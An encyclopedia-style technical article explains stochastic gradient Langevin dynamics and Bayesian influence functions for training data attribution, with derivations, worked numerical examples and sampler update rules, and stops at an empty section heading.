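# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for estimating the influence of training data in neural networks

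## What influence estimates try to measure

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm that draws random samples of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, by adding noise to ordinary training steps. One of its newer uses is training data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training examples shaped a model's behaviour. Training adjusts the weights until the loss is low across a set of examples. The loss on an example measures how badly the network does on it. Attribution estimates how the loss on a query example, such as a photograph that the network misclassifies, would change if a given training example had counted for more or less in training, or had been missing.

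Influence estimates can help find faults in a dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. They had first removed all but four of the young children from the training set, and three of those four had been readmitted. The classifier then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. It was easier to find from the influence scores for one misclassified child, where the four training children each scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients.

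### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, train again and compare the results. In the notation used here, ℓ_i(w) is the loss on training example i when the network has weights w, and φ(w) is the observable whose change is being measured. An observable can be any number computed from the weights, but is most often the loss on a query example. If training on all the data gives weights w* and training without example i gives weights w₋ᵢ, the leave-one-out effect is φ(w₋ᵢ) − φ(w*). When φ is a query loss, a positive value means that removing the example raised the loss, so the example had been helping.

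This takes one retraining per example, so a training set of 50,000 images requires 50,000 more training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*) cut their training sets to 150 and 500 images so they could measure the effect for every pair of training and test examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the effect of removing a training example is often hard to detect, even after retraining. Training starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. They trained a small image classifier ten times with and ten times without each example, kept five late copies of the weights from every run, and tested whether the effect on each test image differed from zero. On 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the p-value averaged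 0.69 over all pairs of training example and test image when the initial weights varied, and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. For handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025 respectively. For most pairs, a single deletion and retraining would therefore mainly measure random variation between runs.

### The classical influence function

Robust statistics has an older shortcut, which Koh and Liang brought into deep learning. Instead of deleting an example, one changes its importance by a tiny amount and takes a derivative. Give each training example a data weight v_i, a multiplier on its loss that equals 1 in ordinary training. The trained weights minimise Σ_k v_k ℓ_k(w), so they depend on the data weights, and at the minimum the gradient is zero:

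Σ_k v_k ∇ℓ_k(w*(v)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to v_i, at v = 1, gives

∇ℓ_i(w*) + H · dw*/dv_i = 0

Here H is the Hessian of the summed training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Solving for dw*/dv_i and applying the chain rule to φ gives the classical influence function:

dφ/dv_i = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w*)

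The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ_i is the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest, and giving the example more weight pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a displacement, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. The last factor, ∇φ, converts the displacement into a change in the observable.

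With a single weight, the expression reduces to −g_φ g_i / h, where g_φ and g_i are the two slopes and h is the curvature. Halving the curvature doubles the influence. Deleting example i means moving v_i from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect is the influence with its sign reversed.

For simple models the shortcut works well. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 55,000 handwritten digits, took a misclassified test image, and retrained without each of the 500 examples with the largest predicted influence in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss agreed closely. They also reported a correlation of 0.86 on a convolutional network, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining started from the already trained weights, which avoided most of the randomness that Nguyen and colleagues later measured.

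### Degenerate minima and very large matrices

The derivation assumes that H has an inverse, which is true when the loss curves upward in every direction away from w*, as it does at the bottom of a bowl. Training a neural network usually ends somewhere much flatter. A minimum is degenerate if the loss is flat to second order in some directions, and along those directions the formula divides by zero.

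In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a network with about 5,000 weights. After training, most of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, were close to zero, and a few were much larger. Many are near zero partly because, for a network with a single output, the Hessian near a minimum is approximately a sum of one rank-one matrix per training example. With M weights and N examples, at least M − N eigenvalues of that approximation are therefore exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues also found small negative eigenvalues long after training had stopped making progress, which means the network had not reached a minimum. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) reports the same large cluster near zero with a few outliers, and traces it to symmetries in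 the loss.

Curvature can fail to describe a minimum even when a model has only two weights. The loss w₁² + w₂² is an ordinary bowl, but the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so its Hessian there cannot be inverted. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) instead considers the set of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the area of this set shrinks in proportion to the tolerance for the bowl and to its fourth root for the degenerate loss. The exponents, 1 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLC) of the two minima. A lower coefficient means the weights have more room to move without raising the loss much.

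The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle. A network with d weights has a Hessian with d² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by using iterative solvers that use only its product with a vector. But each product takes at least as much computation as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of them.

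### Damping and EK-FAC

Damping deals with the missing inverse by replacing H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive number. This adds γ to every eigenvalue. In the single-weight case the influence becomes −g_φ g_i / (h + γ), which stays finite when h is zero. Adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the training loss changes H in the same way. The penalty pulls the weights toward their trained values w*, so damped influence measures a different quantity, namely how the network would respond to a change in the data if its weights were held near w*.

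How much this matters is the subject of Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- retraining starts from fresh random weights, whereas the formula describes a response that starts from the trained ones;
- damping holds the weights back;
- training usually stops before it converges, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer;
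- the formula is linear in the data weight;
- the solver for the inverse is approximate.

Across image, regression and language tasks, the first three parts made up most of the gap, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Based on this, Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question, namely which weights result from changing an example's importance while keeping the network's weights and predictions close to those of the trained network. Their version also replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still describes the damped Gauss–Newton matrix as the practical form of the method. The reinterpretation convincingly explains what the formula computes, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know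 what retraining would do.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it practical to invert an approximation of the curvature matrix for large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method treats the layers of the network as unrelated, so the matrix reduces to one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs, which makes the block a Kronecker product, a large matrix built from two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of about 1,000 rows each replace a block with a million rows. The method then measures the curvature from data along directions given by the eigenvectors of the small matrices,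 adds the damping term and inverts. Grosse and colleagues found the results about as accurate as those of an iterative solver, with far less computation. They applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron layers, and they did not test whether the damped target captures what happens in training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) also reports that EK-FAC gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation, in a comparison on a language model with about 1.6 million multilayer perceptron and attention parameters combined.

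### From one network to a cloud of networks

Another way to avoid the inverse is to look at many points near w* instead of describing the landscape by its curvature at one point. This approach relies on two ideas from Bayesian statistics.

The first is the posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data. Suppose each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, as it is for most classifiers and language models. Then the posterior density at w is proportional to exp(−Σ_i ℓ_i(w)) times a prior, a distribution that expresses which weights were plausible before seeing any data. Weights with a low total loss are probable. Flat directions cause no division by zero here, because the distribution spreads out along them as far as the prior allows. Nguyen and colleagues had already argued for treating a trained network as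 one draw from a distribution, because the result depends so much on the random seed.

Averages over such a distribution are impossible to compute exactly when there are millions of weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the second idea, approximates them with a random walk. The walk is a Markov chain, meaning that the rule for choosing the next point uses only the current point. With a suitable rule, the fraction of time the chain spends in each region approaches that region's probability. The average of an observable along the chain then approaches its average under the posterior. Neighbouring points on the walk resemble each other, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

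Traditional Langevin samplers need a gradient over the entire training set at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples, so a step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues used SGLD to estimate the local learning coefficient. They needed to sample networks near one particular trained network, whereas the full posterior covers every network that fits the data, so they replaced the prior with a Gaussian centred on w*, the trained network's parameters. The Gaussian's strength γ sets how close the sampled networks stay to the original. They ran the sampler on image and language models, and on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

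In 2025, researchers at Timaeus and several universities proposed using the same cloud for attribution. Their paper, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* by Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It replaces φ(w*), the observable at a single network, with the average of φ over the cloud. The derivative of that average with respect to the data weight v_i is the Bayesian influence function (BIF). It equals minus the covariance between φ and ℓ_i across the sampled networks, so calculating it requires recorded losses but no Hessian. Statisticians had already studied this covariance as the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife. Kreer and colleagues restricted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network and applied it to language models with billions of parameters.

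The Gaussian that keeps the samples near the trained weights adds the same quadratic term as damping, so it changes the question in the same way, to one about the response close to those weights. The new estimate avoids the independence assumptions of EK-FAC, which cause errors that remain however much data goes into the fit. But it depends on the chain sampling the posterior faithfully, which Kreer and colleagues call notoriously difficult for degenerate models, and on a choice of γ for which they know of no rigorous rule.

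## Influence as a covariance under a posterior near the trained weights

The Bayesian influence function equals a negative covariance, and the proof takes only a few lines of calculus. It starts from a posterior in which every training example carries its own data weight:

p(w) = exp(−Σ_k v_k ℓ_k(w)) π(w) / Z(v)

Here π is the prior, and the normalising constant Z(v) is the integral of the numerator over all weights w. When every v_k is 1, the distribution is the ordinary posterior.

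The posterior expectation E[φ] is the average of an observable φ over this distribution, which is a ratio of two integrals:

E[φ] = N(v) / Z(v), where N(v) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−Σ_k v_k ℓ_k(w)) π(w) dw

Differentiating the exponential with respect to v_i brings down a factor of −ℓ_i(w). The two integrals therefore change at the rates

dN/dv_i = −Z · E[φ ℓ_i]

dZ/dv_i = −Z · E[ℓ_i]

and the quotient rule gives, at v = 1,

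dE[φ]/dv_i = −E[φ ℓ_i] + E[φ] E[ℓ_i] = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ)

The only step that needs care is moving the derivative inside the integral, which works if the integrands stay below some function with a finite integral. The argument does not require a minimum, a gradient or a Hessian. The observable φ does not have to be differentiable, so it could equal 1 when the network classifies a photograph correctly and 0 when it does not.

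Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) illustrate the result in *Patterning in Practice* with a cloud of sampled networks. Changing the data multiplies each network's probability by a factor that depends on its loss. Giving example i more weight shifts probability from networks with above-average loss on i to networks with below-average loss on i. If the networks that gain probability also tend to have lower values of φ, the average of φ falls. If φ is uncorrelated with the loss on i, the average does not change to first order.

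### A mean fitted to three points

A model with a single weight w illustrates the identity. Suppose the training data are the numbers 0, 2 and 4, and the loss on a point z is (w − z)²/2, so that training fits the mean. The summed loss is (3/2)(w − 2)² plus a constant. With a flat prior, the posterior is N(2, 1/3), a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/3. The query is the point 3, so its loss is φ(w) = (w − 3)²/2.

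Let u = w − 2 be the deviation from the fitted mean, and let a = z − 2 be the position of a training point relative to it. Leaving out constants, which do not affect a covariance,

φ = u²/2 − u and ℓ_z = u²/2 − a·u

Under the posterior, u has mean 0 and variance 1/3. Because it is Gaussian, u and u² are uncorrelated, and u² has variance 2 · (1/3)² = 2/9. The covariance is therefore

Cov(ℓ_z, φ) = (1/4)(2/9) + a/3 = 1/18 + a/3

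The classical influence comes from −g_φ g_i / h, with curvature h = 3 and both slopes taken at w = 2.

| Training point | Classical influence | Bayesian influence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.667 | −0.722 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.056 |
| 0 | +0.667 | +0.611 |

When φ is a loss, a negative influence means the example helps, because giving it more weight lowers the query loss. Giving the point 4 more weight moves the fitted mean up from 2 toward the query at 3, while giving the point 0 more weight moves it away. Deleting a point has the opposite effect. An example's influence on its own loss is the negative of a variance, so it is never positive.

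The two methods differ most visibly on the point 2. It lies exactly on the fitted mean, so giving it extra weight does not move the mean, and its classical influence is zero. Its Bayesian influence is not zero, because the extra weight also narrows the posterior, which brings the sampled values of w slightly closer to the query on average.

Differentiating E[φ] directly confirms the value for the point 4. If that point has weight v and the others keep a weight of 1, the posterior is Gaussian with mean m = (2 + 4v)/(2 + v) and variance 1/(2 + v). The expected query loss is

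E[φ] = ½(m − 3)² + ½ · 1/(2 + v)

At v = 1 the mean is 2 and its derivative is 6/(2 + v)² = 2/3, so the first term changes at a rate of (2 − 3)(2/3) = −2/3. The second changes at a rate of −1/18. Their sum is −0.722, which matches the covariance.

This number is still a derivative, and deleting one of three points is a large change. Removing the point 4 leaves the posterior N(1, 1/2) and raises the expected query loss from 0.667 to 2.25, an increase of 1.58, whereas the derivative predicts 0.72. Removing one example from many thousands is a much smaller change, and in the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the linear approximation caused little of the classical method's error.

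### Earlier uses in statistics

The identity predates its use on neural networks. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, prove it for any smooth change to the logarithm of a posterior density, under the condition on integrals described above. They say that versions of it had appeared many times before, citing work by Diaconis and Freedman from 1986 and by Basu, Gustafson and Pérez with their co-authors from 1996 onwards. That earlier work was on robustness, meaning how much a Bayesian conclusion depends on choices such as the prior. A parameter of the prior enters the density much as a data weight does, so one set of posterior samples is enough to estimate how the conclusion would change under a slightly different prior.

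Giordano and colleagues applied the identity in reverse to variational Bayes, a fast approximation that often gets posterior means right but typically underestimates variances. They calculated how its means respond to small changes in the model and treated those derivatives as estimates of the covariances.

*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) develops a method that uses the data weights to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if one collected the data again. The standard method, the bootstrap, draws many artificial datasets from the original one and runs a sampler on each. The Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife runs the sampler only once, then computes the covariance between the quantity of interest and each data point's log-likelihood. It multiplies each covariance by the number of points N and takes the variance of the resulting scores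 across the data.

For the fitted weight w in the three-point example, the scores are −2, 0 and 2, with a variance of 8/3. Dividing by three gives 8/9 as the variance of the posterior mean under fresh data, which matches the textbook formula for the variance of an average. The posterior's variance is only 1/3, because the squared loss corresponds to a noise variance of 1 and these points are more spread out than that. The data weights therefore contain information about resampling that the posterior's width does not.

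Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, calls the derivative the local case sensitivity. Iba works with log-likelihoods, which are losses with the sign reversed, so the formula has no minus sign. The same paper gives a formula for the second derivative, which is a three-way version of the covariance:

d²E[φ]/dv_i dv_j = E[(φ − E[φ]) (ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i]) (ℓ_j − E[ℓ_j])]

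For the point 4 in the example, when i and j both refer to that point, this equals 25/27, or 0.926. Adding half of it to the first-order prediction of 0.72 gives an estimated deletion effect of 1.19. This closes a little over half of the gap to the true value of 1.58, using the same posterior samples.

### The localised posterior

The ordinary posterior of a neural network may spread over many separate basins of low loss, as Wang and colleagues point out. Replacing the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w* gives the localised posterior:

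p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the mean training loss, so nL is the summed loss over the n examples, and γ is the localisation strength. The inverse temperature β multiplies the losses and is 1 for now. One could instead restrict the posterior to a small ball around w*, but a Gaussian pull is easier to build into a sampler.

The derivation still holds because the Gaussian replaces the prior π and does not depend on the data weights. The local influence is again −Cov(ℓ_i, φ), now taken over the localised posterior. The Gaussian also keeps Z finite. Under a flat prior, the posterior would spread without limit along any direction in which the loss is exactly flat, making Z infinite. With the Gaussian, the integrals converge as long as the losses are non-negative and grow no faster than some power of the size of the weights.

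A limitation of the localised posterior is that w* stays fixed while the data weights change. Retraining on changed data would lead to different weights, and a new localised posterior would be centred there. The derivative leaves out this shift and measures only how the posterior changes while it is still pulled towards the old weights. Setting γ = 3 in the three-point example, with the pull centred on 2, narrows the posterior to N(2, 1/6). The influence of the point 4 shrinks from −0.722 to −0.347, although the data and the query are the same.

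The identity also applies to a probability distribution, while real networks come from an optimiser. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for degenerate models, describes how posteriors behave around flat regions of the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether this geometry also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. The covariance can therefore be an exact derivative of the posterior average and still poorly predict how retraining would change the network.

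### The damped influence function as a leading term

Kreer and colleagues connect the covariance to the classical formula with a Taylor expansion. Let Δ = w − w* be the displacement from the trained weights, let g_φ and g_i be the gradients of φ and ℓ_i at w*, and let H_φ and H_i be their Hessians. Then

φ(w) = φ(w*) + g_φᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_φΔ + …

ℓ_i(w) = ℓ_i(w*) + g_iᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_iΔ + …

The next step assumes that the posterior is Gaussian. If w* is a minimum of the summed loss and H is the Hessian of that loss at w*, the exponent of the localised posterior has curvature A = H + γI there. The matching Gaussian has mean w* and covariance A⁻¹.

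Multiplying out the two series gives one covariance for each pair of terms:

- the two linear terms contribute g_φᵀA⁻¹g_i;
- a linear and a quadratic term contribute nothing, because the Gaussian is symmetric around w*;
- the two quadratic terms contribute ½ tr(H_φA⁻¹H_iA⁻¹), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The Bayesian influence is minus the total:

BIF = −g_φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g_i − ½ tr(H_φA⁻¹H_iA⁻¹) − …

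The first term is the damped classical influence function, with the localisation strength γ as the damping. Without localisation, γ = 0 and A = H, so the first term becomes the undamped formula and the second becomes −½ tr(H_φH⁻¹H_iH⁻¹).

In the three-point example, H is 3 and both of the other Hessians are 1, so the trace term is −1/18 for every training point. Each Bayesian influence in the table is therefore about 0.056 lower than the classical one. The losses are quadratic and the posterior is Gaussian, so the series ends after two terms and their sum is exact.

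The trace term describes the narrowing of the posterior. It is negative whenever the query loss and the training loss both curve upward, which makes every example appear slightly helpful. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score each training example by how much it reduces uncertainty about a prediction, and they derive an expression of the same form. In their Gaussian model, extra weight on a training point lowers the variance of the query prediction in proportion to the squared covariance between the predictions at the two points. For a linear model with squared loss, the trace term is, in magnitude, half of such a squared covariance.

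### Where the Gaussian assumption breaks down

The first term dominates only if two conditions hold. One is that the dataset is large. H is a sum over examples and grows in proportion to n, so the first term shrinks like 1/n and the trace term like 1/n². Other corrections are also of order 1/n². Some come from pairing a linear term with a cubic one, which Kreer and colleagues include in the remainder of their series. Others come from the posterior's asymmetry, which a Gaussian cannot represent. Giordano and Broderick's expansion of a posterior expectation contains such a term, which depends on the third derivative of the log-likelihood. For losses that are far from quadratic, the trace term is therefore only one of several corrections of similar size.

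The other condition is that the posterior becomes Gaussian as data accumulate. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this for regular models. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines a model as regular at some weights if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite there, which means that a small step in any direction changes the predicted probabilities roughly in proportion to the length of the step. Other models are singular, including neural networks of virtually any architecture. Kreer and colleagues state that their assumption does not hold for deep networks.

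In a flat direction H contributes nothing, however large n becomes, so the Gaussian approximation has variance 1/γ in that direction and the higher terms need not shrink as the dataset grows. For example, consider a model with one weight and one training example, with loss ℓ(w) = w⁴, and let the query be the same example. At the minimum w* = 0 both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, so the damped classical influence and the trace term are zero for every positive γ. The true Bayesian influence is −Var(w⁴), which is nonzero and equals −1/4 with a flat prior and no localisation.

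Keeping more terms does not make the Gaussian approximation accurate. At γ = 1 it replaces the posterior with the standard normal distribution, under which w⁴ has a variance of 96. Under the actual localised posterior, proportional to exp(−w⁴ − w²/2), the variance is about 0.15. The approximation overestimates the variance because it omits the w⁴ term in the exponent, which keeps samples close to zero. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) works out another minimal example of a direction that the Hessian misses. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how a posterior average responds to a shift in the data distribution.

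The expansion is best read as a consistency check. It shows that the Bayesian influence agrees with the classical formula in the setting statisticians designed that formula for, and it explains why localisation and damping play the same role. Kreer and colleagues call the new quantity a higher-order generalisation of the damped influence function, which is a fair description of the definition. But the expansion gives no reason to expect the two to agree closely on a real network. It also doesn't show which would better predict retraining when they differ, because the extra terms describe the posterior more fully, and the posterior may not resemble the outcome of training.

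Giordano and Broderick's results suggest similar caution. Their proof that the jackknife variance is accurate requires a single best parameter value, a positive definite information matrix and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow. They also argue that the estimate is inconsistent in general when the number of parameters grows with the data, meaning that its error does not vanish even with unlimited data. The derivative is still a covariance in that case, but the first-order approximation no longer accurately describes how the average varies across datasets.

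### The factor β

So far the inverse temperature has been 1. In practice researchers choose it, because it is not obvious that n examples constrain a network trained by an optimiser as strongly as they constrain a posterior. With data weights, the exponent becomes −β Σ_k v_k ℓ_k(w). Differentiating with respect to v_i now brings down −βℓ_i(w), and the identity becomes

dE[φ]/dv_i = −β Cov(ℓ_i, φ)

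Wang and colleagues give this form. Many other publications leave β out. Kreer and colleagues take the identity from *Structural Inference* (2025), which applies it to susceptibilities. They state it without a temperature, then introduce one in their sampler. Their published algorithm returns the covariance without β or the minus sign, so a positive output marks a helpful example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes β in the posterior but not in the influence, which it defines as −Cov(ℓ_i, φ).

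For most purposes the omission is harmless. Within one set of samples β is the same positive number for every pair of examples, so leaving it out rescales all the scores and keeps their order. Correlations are unaffected too. In the three-point example with β = 0.1, the posterior widens to N(2, 10/3):

| Training point | −Cov(ℓ_i, φ) | Exact derivative, −β Cov(ℓ_i, φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12.22 | −1.222 |
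| 2 | −5.56 | −0.556 |
| 0 | +1.11 | +0.111 |

The factor β is needed to estimate the size of an effect, such as how far a loss will rise when a group of examples is removed. Practitioners usually tune the product nβ as one number, so β itself can be very small. With n = 50,000 training examples and nβ = 1,000, β is 0.02, and the covariance without this factor is fifty times the derivative. The factor is also needed to compare scores across temperatures, though changing the temperature also changes the posterior and can therefore change the ranking.

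Including β also clarifies the link to damping. The Gaussian approximation now has curvature βH + γI, and multiplying the leading covariance by β gives

−β g_φᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g_i = −g_φᵀ(H + (γ/β)I)⁻¹g_i

The effective damping is therefore γ/β. In this approximation, a chain run at β = 0.02 with γ = 1 corresponds to a classical influence function with a damping of 50 added to the Hessian of the summed loss.

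## How stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws weights

Estimating the covariance between two losses requires many sets of weights drawn from the localised posterior. The posterior's normalising constant is an intractable integral, but it does not depend on w, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density:

∇ log p(w) = −nβ ∇L(w) − γ(w − w*)

The first term is the ordinary training gradient multiplied by −nβ. The second pulls the weights toward their trained values. A Langevin sampler needs only this two-term gradient and a source of random numbers.

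### The Langevin diffusion

The sampler approximates a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, write it as

dw = ½ ∇ log p(w) dt + dB

The first part, the drift, moves the weights toward more probable values. The second, Brownian motion, adds independent Gaussian noise with variance dt to each weight over a short time dt.

Under fairly mild conditions, p is the stationary distribution of this process, so a large population of networks that already follows p continues to follow it, although each network keeps moving. This happens because two flows of probability cancel at every point. The drift carries networks toward denser regions at a rate of p · ½∇ log p, which equals ½∇p, and the noise spreads them toward sparser ones at a rate of −½∇p.

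In the three-point example, with β = 1 and γ = 3, the localised posterior is N(2, 1/6) and the drift is −3(w − 2). The weight would settle at 2 without the noise, which keeps it fluctuating around 2 with a variance of 1/6.

### Steps of finite length

A computer has to replace continuous time with steps of some length ε:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2) ∇ log p(w_t) + √ε η_t

Here η_t holds one standard normal random number per weight, so the noise has variance ε. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which Hitchcock and Hoogland trace to a 1981 proposal by Parisi.

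The drift scales with ε and the noise with √ε because the variances of independent noise terms add up. If one step is split into 100 steps of length ε/100, the hundred small drifts add up to roughly the original drift, and the hundred noise variances add up to exactly ε. If the noise scaled with ε instead, the total noise would shrink as the steps became finer, and the algorithm would turn into gradient descent.

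The ratio of the drift to the noise variance also affects which distribution the chain samples from. Doubling the noise variance without changing the drift makes the chain sample from a distribution proportional to √p, as if nβ and γ had both been halved. An error in the noise scale therefore has the same effect as an error in the temperature.

Publications define the step size differently. Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, multiply the gradient by ε and use noise of variance 2ε at a temperature of 1. The algorithm is the same, but their step size of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 in the convention used here.

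### Minibatches and the localised update

Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient in each step with a minibatch estimate. For the localised posterior, the update that Kreer and colleagues use is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ_{k∈B_t} ∇ℓ_k(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + N(0, ε)

where B_t is a random minibatch of m examples.

The sum in the first term covers only m examples, so the factor n/m scales it up to estimate the sum over all n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible minibatches is the full gradient. The factor β controls how strongly the data affect the weights. The pull toward w* is proportional to the weights' distance from w* and involves no data, so it is exact. The last term adds new Gaussian noise to every weight at each step, independent of the data and the current weights.

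The chain starts at w*, where the pull is zero. Kreer and colleagues usually run several chains from this point, which differ only in their minibatches and noise.

Apart from the added noise, the SGLD update is close to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic algorithm for training networks. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares the two. SGD's randomness comes only from the choice of minibatch, and as its steps shrink it can settle at a single set of weights. SGLD halves the step by convention and adds noise large enough to keep the weights moving through the posterior.

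The gradient part of an SGLD step equals an SGD step on the mean loss with a learning rate of εnβ/2. For example, with nβ = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the learning rate is 0.05, and the noise moves each weight by about 0.01 per step.

### One update by hand

In the three-point example, n = 3 and the gradient of the loss on a point z is w − z. Let β = 1, γ = 3, w* = 2 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the chain has reached w = 2.5. With a minibatch of one point, the factor nβ/m is 3. The pull is 3 × (2.5 − 2) = 1.5 whichever point the minibatch contains, and the drift is −0.005 times the sum of the gradient term and the pull.

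| Point in the minibatch | Scaled loss gradient | Pull | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.015 |
| 4 | −4.5 | 1.5 | +0.015 |

If the minibatch contains the point 4, the drift is +0.015, which moves the weight away from 2. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1. If the standard normal draw is −0.7, the noise contributes −0.07, and the new weight is 2.5 + 0.015 − 0.07 = 2.445.

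The three drifts average −0.015, the same as the drift from the full gradient. This average drift closes 3% of the distance to 2. A typical noise kick is more than six times as large, so you can learn little about the posterior's shape from a single step. The drift has an effect over many steps because on average it points toward 2, while the kicks partly cancel. After about 33 steps, most of the effect of the starting position is gone.

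### Decreasing and constant steps

The choice of minibatch adds noise that the diffusion does not contain. In the example, the three possible drifts have a variance of 0.0006, which is 6% of the injected variance of 0.01. Cutting ε to 0.001 divides the minibatch variance by 100 but the injected variance by only 10, so the ratio falls to 0.6%. In general, minibatch noise has a variance of order ε² and injected noise has a variance of order ε, so the injected noise dominates when the steps are small (*A Divergence Bound for Hybrids of MCMC and Variational Inference*, 2017).

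Welling and Teh therefore let the step size shrink as the chain runs. Li and colleagues give the usual conditions that the step sizes ε_t must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum. The schedule ε_t = a/t meets both. The first condition lets the chain reach the bulk of the posterior however far away it starts. The second keeps the total variance from minibatches finite, while the total injected variance grows without limit. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) describes this argument as intuitive and studies the algorithm's long-run behaviour rigorously.

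As the step size shrinks, the algorithm also shifts from mostly optimising to sampling. Early steps are large and the gradient dominates, but the noise dominates as the steps get smaller. This suits Welling and Teh's aim of getting from an untrained model to posterior samples in one run, but attribution starts from a network that is already trained.

Kreer and colleagues use a constant step size ε, and Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that fixed steps are common in practice. A constant step makes better use of a short chain. With the schedule a/t, the first 1,000 steps cover only about 7.5a units of the diffusion's time, compared with 1,000a for a constant step of a, so the later draws are nearly copies of one another. Constant steps also simplify the estimate because every draw counts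 equally in an average or covariance, whereas Li and colleagues, who use shrinking steps, weight each draw by its step size. But a constant step leaves an error that running the chain for longer does not remove.

Classical Markov chain Monte Carlo removes the error caused by finite steps with a Metropolis–Hastings test. The algorithm treats each new position as a proposal. It multiplies the target density at the new position by the probability density of proposing the reverse move, then divides the result by the target density at the old position times the probability density of proposing the forward move. If this ratio is at least 1, the algorithm accepts the move. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. If it rejects the move, the chain stays at the old position for that step.

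For the move from 2.5 to 2.445, with proposals based on the full gradient, the acceptance ratio is 1.002, so the algorithm would accept the move. At this step size the acceptance test would change very little, but it needs the loss on the whole dataset at every step, which would cancel out the computation that minibatches save. *Entropy-SGD* (2016) gives the standard justification for omitting the test, that it becomes unnecessary as the step size goes to zero. In attribution the step size does not go to zero, so this justification holds only approximately.

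### A separate step size for each weight

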